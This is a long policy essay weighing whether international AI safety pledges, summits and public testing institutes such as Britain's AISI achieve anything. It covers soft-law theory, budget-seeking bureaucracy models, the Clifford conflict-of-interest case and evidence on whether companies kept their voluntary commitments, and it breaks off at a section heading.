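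Cheap talk can sometimes be believable. One test, which Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin explain in *Cheap Talk* (1996), is whether speakers would want others to believe them only if they were telling the truth. A government that promises to restrain its AI companies fails this test, because even if it has no intention of doing so, it gains when other governments believe the promise and restrain theirs. But governments that want comparable test results have little to gain by misleading each other about the format, so the Paris Call's promise to publish results in a standard format may be credible without any enforcement. The cheap talk argument is stronger against promises of restraint than against promises to coordinate.

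The two refusals in February 2025 also suggest that signing has some drawbacks for a government. If it had none, the UK and the US would have had little reason to upset their French hosts. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interprets Britain's refusal favourably, as a possible sign that it was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Refusing was harder than joining about 60 other countries, so it was arguably more informative than a signature. But the US also refused, and its vice president had come to warn against regulation. Britain's refusal looks like concern for safety only because Britain was still funding AISI, as the RUSI commentary notes.

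### Whether pledges do harm

Some critics go further and argue that empty pledges are worse than none. They think a pledge may take the place of a law, because ministers can point to it when someone asks what they are doing. Brent Mittelstadt, another of the Oxford academics, said after Bletchley that researchers had already developed ways to deal with the harms of existing AI systems. Mittelstadt wrote that frontier AI "should not be used as an excuse" to avoid regulating those systems. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was arguing that it was too early to legislate.

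The White House accord of September 2026 fits this argument best. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this voluntary accord with EU rules under which the same companies risk fines of up to 3% of their global turnover. Some supporters like the self-regulation that critics fear. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step and as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

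A pledge might also give companies credibility they have not earned. Véliz objected to the prominence of technology executives at Bletchley because their financial interests conflict with regulating themselves. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) described the September call by world leaders and two AI chief executives' proposal for on-site inspectors as "excellent first steps". But Brakel insisted that governments must not build a "liability shield" for the companies. A firm might, for instance, tell a court that it had taken reasonable care because it had kept a government-approved promise, even a very weak one.

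These harms are plausible, but the critics have not shown that they happened. They would need evidence that a government would have passed a law without a pledge to point to. Sunak's reluctance to legislate does not prove this, since he might have been just as reluctant without a summit. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration and adopted the AI Act the following year, so a pledge does not rule out a law.

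The argument is also in tension with the claim that everyone can see the pledges are empty, since a pledge that nobody believed would not reassure anyone. The polls suggest that British and American voters are not easily reassured about AI. A worthless pledge could still do damage if legislators wanted an excuse for inaction, or if a few influential people took it seriously. Csernatoni, more moderately, accepts that voluntary commitments are important early in regulating a technology but objects when governments go no further.

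### Whether vagueness was the price of agreement

Defenders of the Bletchley declaration reply that a stronger one was never available. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor of public management, wrote, "The alternative was nothing at all." Tasioulas conceded that the declaration's value might be largely symbolic, but thought bringing China into the discussion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, gave more weight to the agreement that AI posed security risks. If the British hosts had insisted on binding limits, they would probably have lost China, the US or both.

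The Lowy Institute was not impressed by the breadth of the Bletchley Declaration, pointing out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The US was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023, which weakens the comparison. However, China and the US had both endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, so the declaration was not the first AI text they shared. It was new for both to accept in writing that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.

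CeSIA has had the same difficulty being specific as the governments it criticises. When a commenter in an online discussion complained that the red lines call did not specify any red lines, CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, replied that including one would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure about the wording. The comparison is imperfect, because a campaign group may leave the details to later negotiations, whereas a government declaration is supposed to be the result of negotiations. But if a few people who all want red lines could not settle on one, it is not surprising that 28 governments with competing interests produced something vague.

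The reply is convincing for Bletchley, as a first meeting, but less so for the series as a whole, because vagueness at the start should have made firmer agreement possible later. Instead, the next summit declaration that both China and the US signed, in New Delhi, did not mention frontier AI. In February 2025 the French hosts offered a text with very little on safety, and the US still did not sign it. Neither the US nor China signed the Paris Call, so the need to keep them on board cannot justify its many qualifiers. Its drafters did win the support of several leading AI companies, and the qualifiers may have been necessary for that.

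## The argument that the money pays for idle policy work

Signing a declaration costs a government very little, but summits, institutes and policy teams cost public money, and some critics think most of it is wasted. Their simplest complaint is that taxpayers support officials and policy specialists who go to meetings and write papers while AI companies carry on as before.

*Another 'Institute' for AI?* (Clark, 2024) comes close to making this argument. Clark, who blogs about technology in education, wrote eleven weeks after the Bletchley summit that it had been "little more than a PR event" and that the new British institute, AISI, meant "jobs for the usual suspects". Clark thought the Alan Turing Institute, which the government already funded, could have done the work, and blamed the many existing AI frameworks and papers on "2nd rate academics and plain old grifters". AISI had barely begun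 work, so Clark was predicting more than reporting results.

Other critics share Clark's impatience but want something different. Wallis (2026), in *No, AI control isn’t a ‘globalist hoax’*, complains of time-wasting "babble", but the article's tagline, "Do your damn jobs for once", is a demand for more work, not fewer workers. Alencar (2026), in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*, reports that Davey, the leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, thought the government was doing far too little and wanted a new international agency. *AI overregulation risks human progress*, the Institute of Economic Affairs' response to a speech by Rishi Sunak, warns about excessive rules, though one might expect a free-market think tank to object to the spending.

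Some of the hostility may have little to do with AI. Ciaran Martin, who defended the Bletchley Declaration, argues in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the British state's reputation has suffered so much that almost any ministerial announcement meets "a torrent of cynicism".

Pollsters have not asked about idle policy staff, so nobody knows how many people agree with Clark. The strongest version of the complaint combines four claims:

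- Summits waste money.
- Policy units grow because officials gain from growth.
- Reports and meetings take the place of decisions.
- A small circle of people moves between government, AI companies and donor-funded policy groups, and benefits from doing so.

A person can accept any of these and reject the others.

### The cost of summits

The Bletchley summit cost Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million, according to the department's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024). Whether the money was wasted depends on what governments would have agreed without the summit.

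Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs the following week that its results included the declaration, the scientific report, the testing agreement and a plan for two more summits (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023, transcript). He also admitted that a few months earlier the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. A skeptic could fairly argue that a summit is an expensive way to draw attention to the issue.

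The testing agreement is harder to dismiss. Clifford told the MPs that companies faced growing commercial pressure to release models early and knew too little about national security threats to test for the most extreme risks themselves. Leaders might have reached the same agreement through quieter talks, but the summit gave them a deadline.

The complaint applies more strongly to the later summits. Nadesalingam argues in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that what began at Bletchley as a serious effort has come to look like "a showcase for those selling it". The New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention frontier AI, fits that description fairly well. But a government could stop going to summits and still keep its institute.

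### Niskanen's budget-seeking bureau

The best-known explanation of why a public body might grow too large comes from William Niskanen, an American economist who had worked in the Defense Department. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), Niskanen treated a bureau much as economists treat a firm, except that its managers want a bigger budget instead of a bigger profit. The model has four steps:

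1. Officials' pay, status and influence tend to rise with their bureau's budget, so they try to make the budget as large as possible.
2. The ministers or legislators who fund the bureau know roughly what its work is worth to them, but only the bureau knows what the work costs.
3. The funders have nobody else to buy from, so the bureau can offer a fixed amount of work for a fixed sum and refuse to discuss anything smaller.
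4. The bureau asks for the largest sum that the funders would pay rather than go without, provided that the money covers the work it has promised.

Suppose ministers value a first safety report at £9.5 million and each further report at £1 million less than the one before. Each report costs £6 million to produce. The ministers should buy four, which are worth £32 million and cost £24 million. A fifth would be worth only £5.5 million, less than its cost. But the bureau can offer eight reports for £48 million, which is what eight are worth to the ministers. If they accept, they lose the £8 million gain they would have made by buying four.

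The staff in this example are busy, but they produce eight reports when four would have been enough. They could be idle if the work cost much less than ministers realise. If each report costs only £4 million, the bureau can offer ten for £50 million, the most that ministers would pay for any number of reports, and produce them for £40 million. It can spend the remaining £10 million on surplus staff or a nicer office. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials care about this spare money more than about the total budget, and Niskanen later accepted the point. Their version fits Clark's complaint much better than Niskanen's original does.

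Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, made a different objection in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He argued that senior officials often gain little from managing a large budget and prefer small, prestigious units that do interesting work close to ministers. If he is right, an AI policy team could serve its members' interests without growing much, so a small budget would not prove that the team was useful.

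Some of Niskanen's assumptions fit AISI better than others. Few ministers can judge what it should cost to test a frontier model, so the institute probably knows much more about its costs than they do. But AISI is not the only possible supplier. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. It also points out that AISI has recruited top technical staff on lower salaries than the private sector offers. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main attraction, although prestige or the prospect of a better job later might be.

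Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI systems, which would go beyond its present remit. They suggest this partly because the institute can no longer count on early access to new models. A follower of Niskanen would recognise the pattern, since a bureau whose main task is under threat has good reason to look for another. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri say ministers would have to decide on the wider remit, and warn against overstretching the technical staff.

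### Reports and meetings in place of decisions

A policy unit can be busy and still achieve nothing if nobody acts on its work. Mulgan (2026), a former head of policy at 10 Downing Street, argues in *The AI distraction machine* that technology companies encourage this. Mulgan thinks the companies favour summits, expert panels and research on model safety because these draw talented people away from writing enforceable rules. Mulgan calls AISI's testing "important work" but says it covers a tiny fraction of the risks and has had "little real-world impact".

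Mulgan supports that last point by noting that the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon, not a public institute. This is a reasonable criticism of a body whose job is to find such problems. But it is only one case, and it may understate AISI's work, because when testers report a fault privately, the company can fix it before the public hears of it.

Clifford's evidence to MPs partly supports the view that meetings become an end in themselves. Clifford conceded that counting two future summits as an achievement "may sound facetious", but defended them as chances for governments to check whether they were living up to the Bletchley Declaration. That defence holds only if someone does check, and none of the later declarations assigned anyone to do so.

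The British government's position in the autumn of 2026 is a better example. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that while the prime minister was promising a global code on AI, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese said the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer who copies material without a licence usually risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban.

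But a minister, not an official, declined to legislate. Officials can write excellent advice and still have no effect if ministers do not want to follow it. Dismissing the officials would leave the same ministers with less advice. Mulgan complains that companies have blocked the creation of public institutions strong enough to challenge them, but does not ask for cuts.

### The small circle and the Clifford case

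Skeptics also suspect that AI policy work mainly benefits the people who do it. After Bletchley, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *AI Safety Summit* that organisations focused on catastrophic risk gain influence and money from their connections to powerful technology companies. Bass (2026) went further in a post on X, citing a personal "audit" to accuse independent evaluators and other safety groups of depending on a foundation that holds Anthropic shares. The accusation is unverified, and because it concerns private donations, it would not show that officials waste taxes even if it were true.

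Clifford's career is a better-documented case. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money, since 2022. While in that post, he helped to organise Bletchley, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI. On 2 September 2026, it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA. Anthropic said that the two jobs would not conflict (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

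Two days later, in the letter that also raised the hacking of Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah of the House of Commons science committee told Narayan that the arrangement "creates a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to it and how they would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA held about other firms. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping Clifford out of certain decisions.

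Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying that the new job should not become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". The Guardian described the resignation as forced by pressure from senior MPs (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Clifford replied on X that nobody had asked for his resignation (Darling, 2026, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*). Onwurah said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

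The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. McDonald had since agreed that Clifford would remain as interim chair until 6 November under tighter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process for handling conflicts.

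The original arrangement lasted less than a week after it became public, so the officials who approved it seem to have misjudged how it would look. Darling sees the case as part of a wider pattern. Sunak now advises Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the US administration on AI policy, has joined OpenAI. Penfrat (2026) called Clifford's move "the beautiful revolving door" in a Mastodon post.

Some restraints apply to such moves. The official advice on Sunak's job, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, relied on the 14 months that had passed since he last saw government information and on an undertaking not to advise on specific UK policy. It also conceded that it would be hard to show that everything he knew was out of date.

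None of this is evidence of idleness. Clifford's critics were worried about influence, and an idle official would have little of it. ARIA is also a research funder, not an AI safety body. The case does support the narrower claim that public work on AI can lead to a well-placed private job, which might discourage officials from offending a future employer. Governments cannot easily avoid this problem by hiring only people with no links to AI companies, because much of the expertise is in those companies.

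### Idle or overreaching

Many of the best-known opponents of AI safety work think it has too much effect. At the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and suggested being suspicious when large established companies ask for safety rules. That October, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it.

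Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, made a similar case against the US AI Safety Institute in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024). He objected to the money, saying that the institute had taken $10 million from a fund for upgrading government technology, but his main worry was that Congress had never authorised the institute and that large companies would use it to hold back competitors. This was mostly a fear about what the institute might become, since it evaluated models by agreement and could not order a company to do anything.

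The same policy work cannot be both idle, meaning that it changes nothing companies or governments do, and overreaching, meaning that it changes too much. A critic can consistently make the two charges against different things. Lewis (2023), in *The public has been shut out of the AI debate*, called the Bletchley Declaration "toothless" while objecting that American and European rules were powerful and undemocratic. A critic might also say that a rule burdens companies without making anyone safer. That would be a serious objection, but a rule that burdens companies has an effect, even if a bad one, so it isn't idle.

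Each of these diagnoses has a different remedy. If staff have no useful task, the government should cut their jobs. If they have a useful task but companies can refuse to cooperate, cutting jobs would make things worse, and the government should consider giving staff legal powers. If staff already have too much power, the government should take some away.

AISI's recent difficulties seem to come from its lack of power to compel companies to share their models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing, a week after the news of Clifford's appointment. Later that month, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days. AISI's testers may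 look idle to outsiders when they have no model to test, and the solution is to give them access.

### What the claims predict

Each version of the complaint has consequences that one could check against budgets, staff records and results.

| Claim | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Summits waste money | Texts that diplomats could have settled by ordinary means | Promises, funding or new bodies that governments agreed because of a summit |
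| Policy units grow for their own benefit | Budgets and staff rise faster than the workload, and stay high when a task ends | Units drop finished tasks; their costs compare well with those of other testers |
| Reports replace decisions | Ministers cite a coming report as a reason to wait; few recommendations lead to action | Companies fix faults that testers found; ministers change policy on advice |
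| A small circle benefits | The same people fill most posts, and companies they later join get gentler treatment | Open recruitment; long gaps between jobs; findings that embarrass likely employers |

A rising budget would not by itself confirm Niskanen's account, because a useful institute would also need more money to test the more capable models companies have been releasing. Cost per evaluation would be more informative, especially when compared with that of a non-profit doing similar work. The complaint would also be more plausible if most new recruits wrote strategies and organised events than if most tested models.

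The interruption to AISI's access is a rough test of whether its staff are idle or powerless. If the institute produced much less while it was waiting for models and recovered afterwards, lack of access was probably what held it back. If it produced just as little before and after the interruption, Clark's explanation would be more plausible. Seventeen days is a short time for such a comparison, and much of the relevant work is confidential, so outsiders might need an auditor who can see the institute's records to make it.

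## The argument that pledges and institutes are worth having

The organisers of the Bletchley summit never claimed that its pledges were enforceable. Matt Clifford told MPs a week later that the declaration was "not a treaty". He said the companies that had agreed to testing could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but he believed they had agreed in good faith (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

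Other supporters have shown their view mainly by taking part. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on AISI's advisory board. In the September 2026 call that Finland's president published, the signatories asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms", so they presumably thought some were worth keeping.

### Why governments sign texts that do not bind them

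The Bletchley Declaration is an example of soft law: agreed norms that are written down but not legally binding. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal wrote one of the best-known accounts of why states use it, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). As Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, explain, Abbott and Snidal compare agreements in three respects:

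- obligation: whether the parties have a legal duty
- precision: how clearly the parties have defined what they must do
- delegation: whether a third party, such as a court, can interpret and apply the rules

The Bletchley Declaration is weak in binding force, outside judgment and precision. The Seoul company commitments are no more binding and have no outside judge, but they are much more precise.

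Non-binding agreements are easier to negotiate and revise than binding ones, and governments give up less control by signing them. Companies can sign them too. Non-binding agreements also make it easier for a government to agree to different terms with different countries. Clifford told MPs that the British had always planned to leave China out of the testing agreement, partly because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

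Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, describe a less obvious advantage of non-binding agreements. A state that breaks a binding agreement damages its reputation and may face retaliation, which harms both sides. Governments that expect some breaches may prefer a non-binding text because the stronger penalties of a binding one would do more harm than they prevented.

The lack of a binding treaty may have helped Britain in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. Britain lobbied, and access resumed. If a treaty had guaranteed access, Britain might have felt obliged to retaliate against a close ally. But a treaty might also have deterred the White House from making the request.

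Defenders have to show that a pledge changed what signatories did, not just that they kept it. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness. A government complies if its conduct matches the text, even if it would have done the same anyway, but the text is effective only if it changes what someone does.

### A standard for critics

Once a company has made a written promise, critics can accuse it of breaking its word. In Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders had helped test them. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later.

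That July, the minister Feryal Clark replied to a parliamentary question about Google's compliance by saying the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025)). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

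The lawmakers had complained in their letter that Google would not confirm whether AISI had tested the model. Google replied that AISI had. This was a small gain in transparency, and the lawmakers would have had a weaker case for demanding it without the Seoul text. The letter could not have prompted Google's longer technical report, which had already come out in June, but earlier criticism may have.

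The dispute also shows why precise wording matters. Google had called the March release a "preview" and planned its full report for the final version, so the lawmakers asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can first use a model. The New Delhi Declaration is much vaguer, so nobody could make a similar accusation about it.

This argument assumes that someone checks whether signatories keep their pledges, and that signatories dislike being accused of breaking them. It would fail if companies criticized for breaking their pledges were no more open afterwards than companies that never signed.

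### Cooperation before the facts are clear

Governments can also use soft law to cooperate before they know enough to write binding rules. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that even the developers could not predict what their next models would be able to do. He expected those models to cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, which then powered the paid version of ChatGPT. A detailed law written that autumn might soon have been outdated.

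The terms on which governments test models have changed a good deal since 2023, when the British negotiators asked only for the same form of access that the public would have. By May 2026, developers were frequently giving CAISI, the American testing body, models with reduced or no safeguards so that it could examine dangerous capabilities more thoroughly. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements and that the new ones allow classified testing. Officials could make these changes without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

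Guzman and Meyer argue that states choose soft law partly when they doubt that current rules will suit future conditions. Under soft law, a state can depart from an old rule with little penalty and press the others to adopt a better one. But a state that only wants to avoid a burden can leave just as easily.

The argument depends on governments learning something and then acting on it. Bengio's report was meant to help them learn. Clifford compared it loosely to the work of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, with countries nominating experts who had no big commercial interests. But the experts were not to make recommendations, which left governments to turn the findings into rules.

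Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy, welcomed the Bletchley agreement but feared that people would treat it as "job done", according to PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*. If governments come to agree that a particular danger is real but don't tighten their promises, uncertainty was probably not why those promises were loose.

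### Shared terms

Countries will struggle to write compatible laws if they mean different things by "frontier AI" or "severe risk". Clifford described the Bletchley Declaration as the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, which had been contentious.

Guzman and Meyer would call this a coordination problem, for which a non-binding text can be enough. They also point out that American courts consult congressional committee reports when interpreting a law, even though the reports are not law. A regulator could similarly use the Seoul commitments when deciding what a reasonable safety framework should contain.

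Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free tool for evaluating models. Sharing the tool makes it easier for testers to repeat each other's work.

The terms in a pledge provide this benefit only if later lawmakers borrow them and would otherwise have chosen incompatible ones. Finding the same phrase in a pledge and a law doesn't prove this, since both may have taken it from researchers or companies. Lawmakers may also copy a pledge's weaknesses, such as the phrase "as appropriate" in the Seoul text.

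### When soft law works against binding law

Abbott and Snidal describe three routes to stronger cooperation. States can add detail to a general framework, bring more countries into a small group's agreement, or turn a non-binding text into a binding one. The September 2026 call could follow the second route, because it remained open to other leaders.

Shaffer and Pollack think this account is too optimistic. Much of the research assumes that states want roughly the same outcome and worry mainly about cheating. In practice, states often disagree about the rules themselves, because each wants the others to do the adjusting. A government that dislikes a binding rule may then promote a nonbinding text to undermine it. Their main example is the dispute between the US and the EU over genetically modified food. Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to reinforce each other where powerful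 states agree, and to clash where they do not.

The US and the EU disagree about AI regulation as well. The White House accord gives companies a voluntary alternative to the AI Act's approach, although that does not prove its signatories meant to weaken the Act. If companies or American officials cited the accord as a reason for the EU to relax its rules, Shaffer and Pollack's warning would apply.

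### Why testers need policy staff

One argument for public institutes is that the companies have a conflict of interest. Emran Mian, a senior official in the British technology department, told MPs that companies rushing to market should not be "marking their own homework". He added that the science of evaluation was young and needed public funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can also act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers.

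AISI needs policy staff as well as engineers because it has no legal power to demand a model, so someone has to negotiate for access. Clifford called the access agreements "hugely complex" because they involve commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The British got companies to promise not to use the testers' inputs in future models. This matters because testers have to ask dangerous questions to check whether a model would help a terrorist.

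The government has published one agreement that covers access, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Liz Kendall signed it as technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis signed for the company. The main terms that affect AISI are:

- Google DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models.
- The two will exchange technical information on emerging security risks and on signs that AI progress is accelerating.
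- They will not process personal data between them without a separate agreement.
- The arrangement lasts 36 months, is voluntary and creates no financial commitments.
- Taking part will not help or harm Google in competitions for government contracts.

The last term matters because the memorandum also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service and a version of Gemini for English schools, so AISI is testing the products of a company that hopes to supply the government. An official who understands public contracts should think to ask for such a term, which an engineer might overlook.

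In the memorandum, the parties did not define "priority" access, promise access before release, or set a minimum time for testing. AISI and the company have a separate research agreement that provides for shared data and joint publications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

Policy staff also have to protect confidential findings. A test report might reveal a company's secrets or explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. Mian said there was a "fine balance" between withholding such details and publishing enough for people to trust the results. In the US, experts from several agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, so somebody has to decide who can see which findings.

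Someone must then turn the results into advice. Suppose testers find that a model can complete seven of the ten steps in a cyberattack. A minister needs to know whether criminals could already do this, who is at risk, and whether to warn hospitals or ask the company to delay release. Policy work also includes designing a way for the government to act. After Bletchley, the MP Greg Clark told PoliticsHome that the government would have to act if it found something dangerous, but that "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

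The return of AISI's access in October 2026 supports the claim that testing depends on negotiation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for it (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He would not promise that the access would be permanent. But the public accounts credit a minister and a summit, so they do not show how much AISI's own policy staff contributed.

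The argument also doesn't justify an unlimited number of policy staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff but gives no figure for its policy, operations and strategy teams. If non-profit testers with few or no policy staff got equally good access, and governments used their findings just as often, AISI's policy teams would be hard to defend.

### The argument from scale

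A defender can also argue that even a small reduction in the chance of a disaster is worth AISI's budget, which the institute gives as £66 million a year. The reasoning resembles that for insurance. The spending is worthwhile if:

share of the risk removed × yearly chance of disaster × size of the loss > yearly cost

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster costing £1 trillion. The expected loss is then £10 billion a year, and AISI would break even if it removed 0.66% of that risk. The table combines these invented figures with AISI's real budget.

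| Effect of AISI's work on the risk | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected saving | Saving minus £66 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 5% | 0.95% | £500 million | £434 million |
| Cuts it by 1% | 0.99% | £100 million | £34 million |
| Cuts it by 0.1% | 0.999% | £10 million | −£56 million |
| None | 1% | £0 | −£66 million |
| Raises it by 1% | 1.01% | −£100 million | −£166 million |

A defender does not have to be sure that the work helps. If it has a 20% chance of cutting the risk by 5% and otherwise does nothing, the expected cut is 1% and the budget is still worthwhile. If the chance is only 10%, the expected saving falls from £100 million to £50 million, which is less than the budget.

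The argument fails if the work has no effect, however bad the imagined disaster, because zero multiplied by any loss is still zero. The work could even increase the risk, for example if a weak test reassured a company enough to release a dangerous model.

The argument can also count only what AISI adds. If CAISI or the developer would have found the same fault in time, AISI gets no credit for preventing the disaster. And if the possible loss is large enough, almost any project that might help will pass the test, so the argument cannot show that AISI is a better use of £66 million than, say, a regulator with legal powers.

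Nobody can directly observe a small change in the chance of a rare disaster, but people can check whether the steps needed to produce that change have happened. The argument would lose its force if, whatever AISI found, developers released the same models with the same safeguards and ministers made the same decisions. It would gain support if AISI found a serious fault that others had missed and the developer then fixed it.

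## Whether companies kept the promises they made to governments

AI companies have kept many of their promises to governments and clearly failed to keep a few. They worded others so loosely that nobody can tell whether they kept them. Even a kept promise may prove little, because a company can publish a safety framework and then ignore it, or follow one that it would have written anyway. Researchers know a lot about what companies have published, much less about whether they follow it, and very little about their reasons.

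### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, guarding them against theft and publicly reporting what they could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. Two researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, relying only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blames much of the disagreement on ambiguity in the commitments.

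The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place, with Palantir scoring zero, and 23% in another, with Palantir getting full marks. Both figures are lower than the average for any other commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

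Some high scores mean very little. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no such models, and most of that half passed automatically. Every company described what its models could do, but companies have to do that anyway to sell them.

A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it, because the researchers counted an action only if the company had published evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. So the 53% is roughly the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm.

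The scoring was also generous in places, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The White House did not make anyone responsible for monitoring the commitments. Some companies published their own accounts of their progress, which Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with. Salesforce, for instance, took credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers suggest requiring companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment.

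### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The main promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit where the frameworks were due: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025 and eight had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names only six companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

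IBM and Samsung account for the difference, and the fairer count is eight, which leaves them out. IBM's document summarises its existing AI governance practices and is not the plan for managing severe risks that the company had promised. Samsung published a safety framework, but it covers AI that runs on devices, a narrower subject than frontier AI.

The number had probably not changed much by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June, 16 months after the deadline, lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as still having no framework.

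Some companies that did publish were late. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released the final version in August.

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, but they were among 17 Chinese companies that promised in December 2024, through a state-backed industry alliance, to assess their models' safety before release. Outsiders cannot easily check that promise either. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

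### What the frameworks commit companies to do

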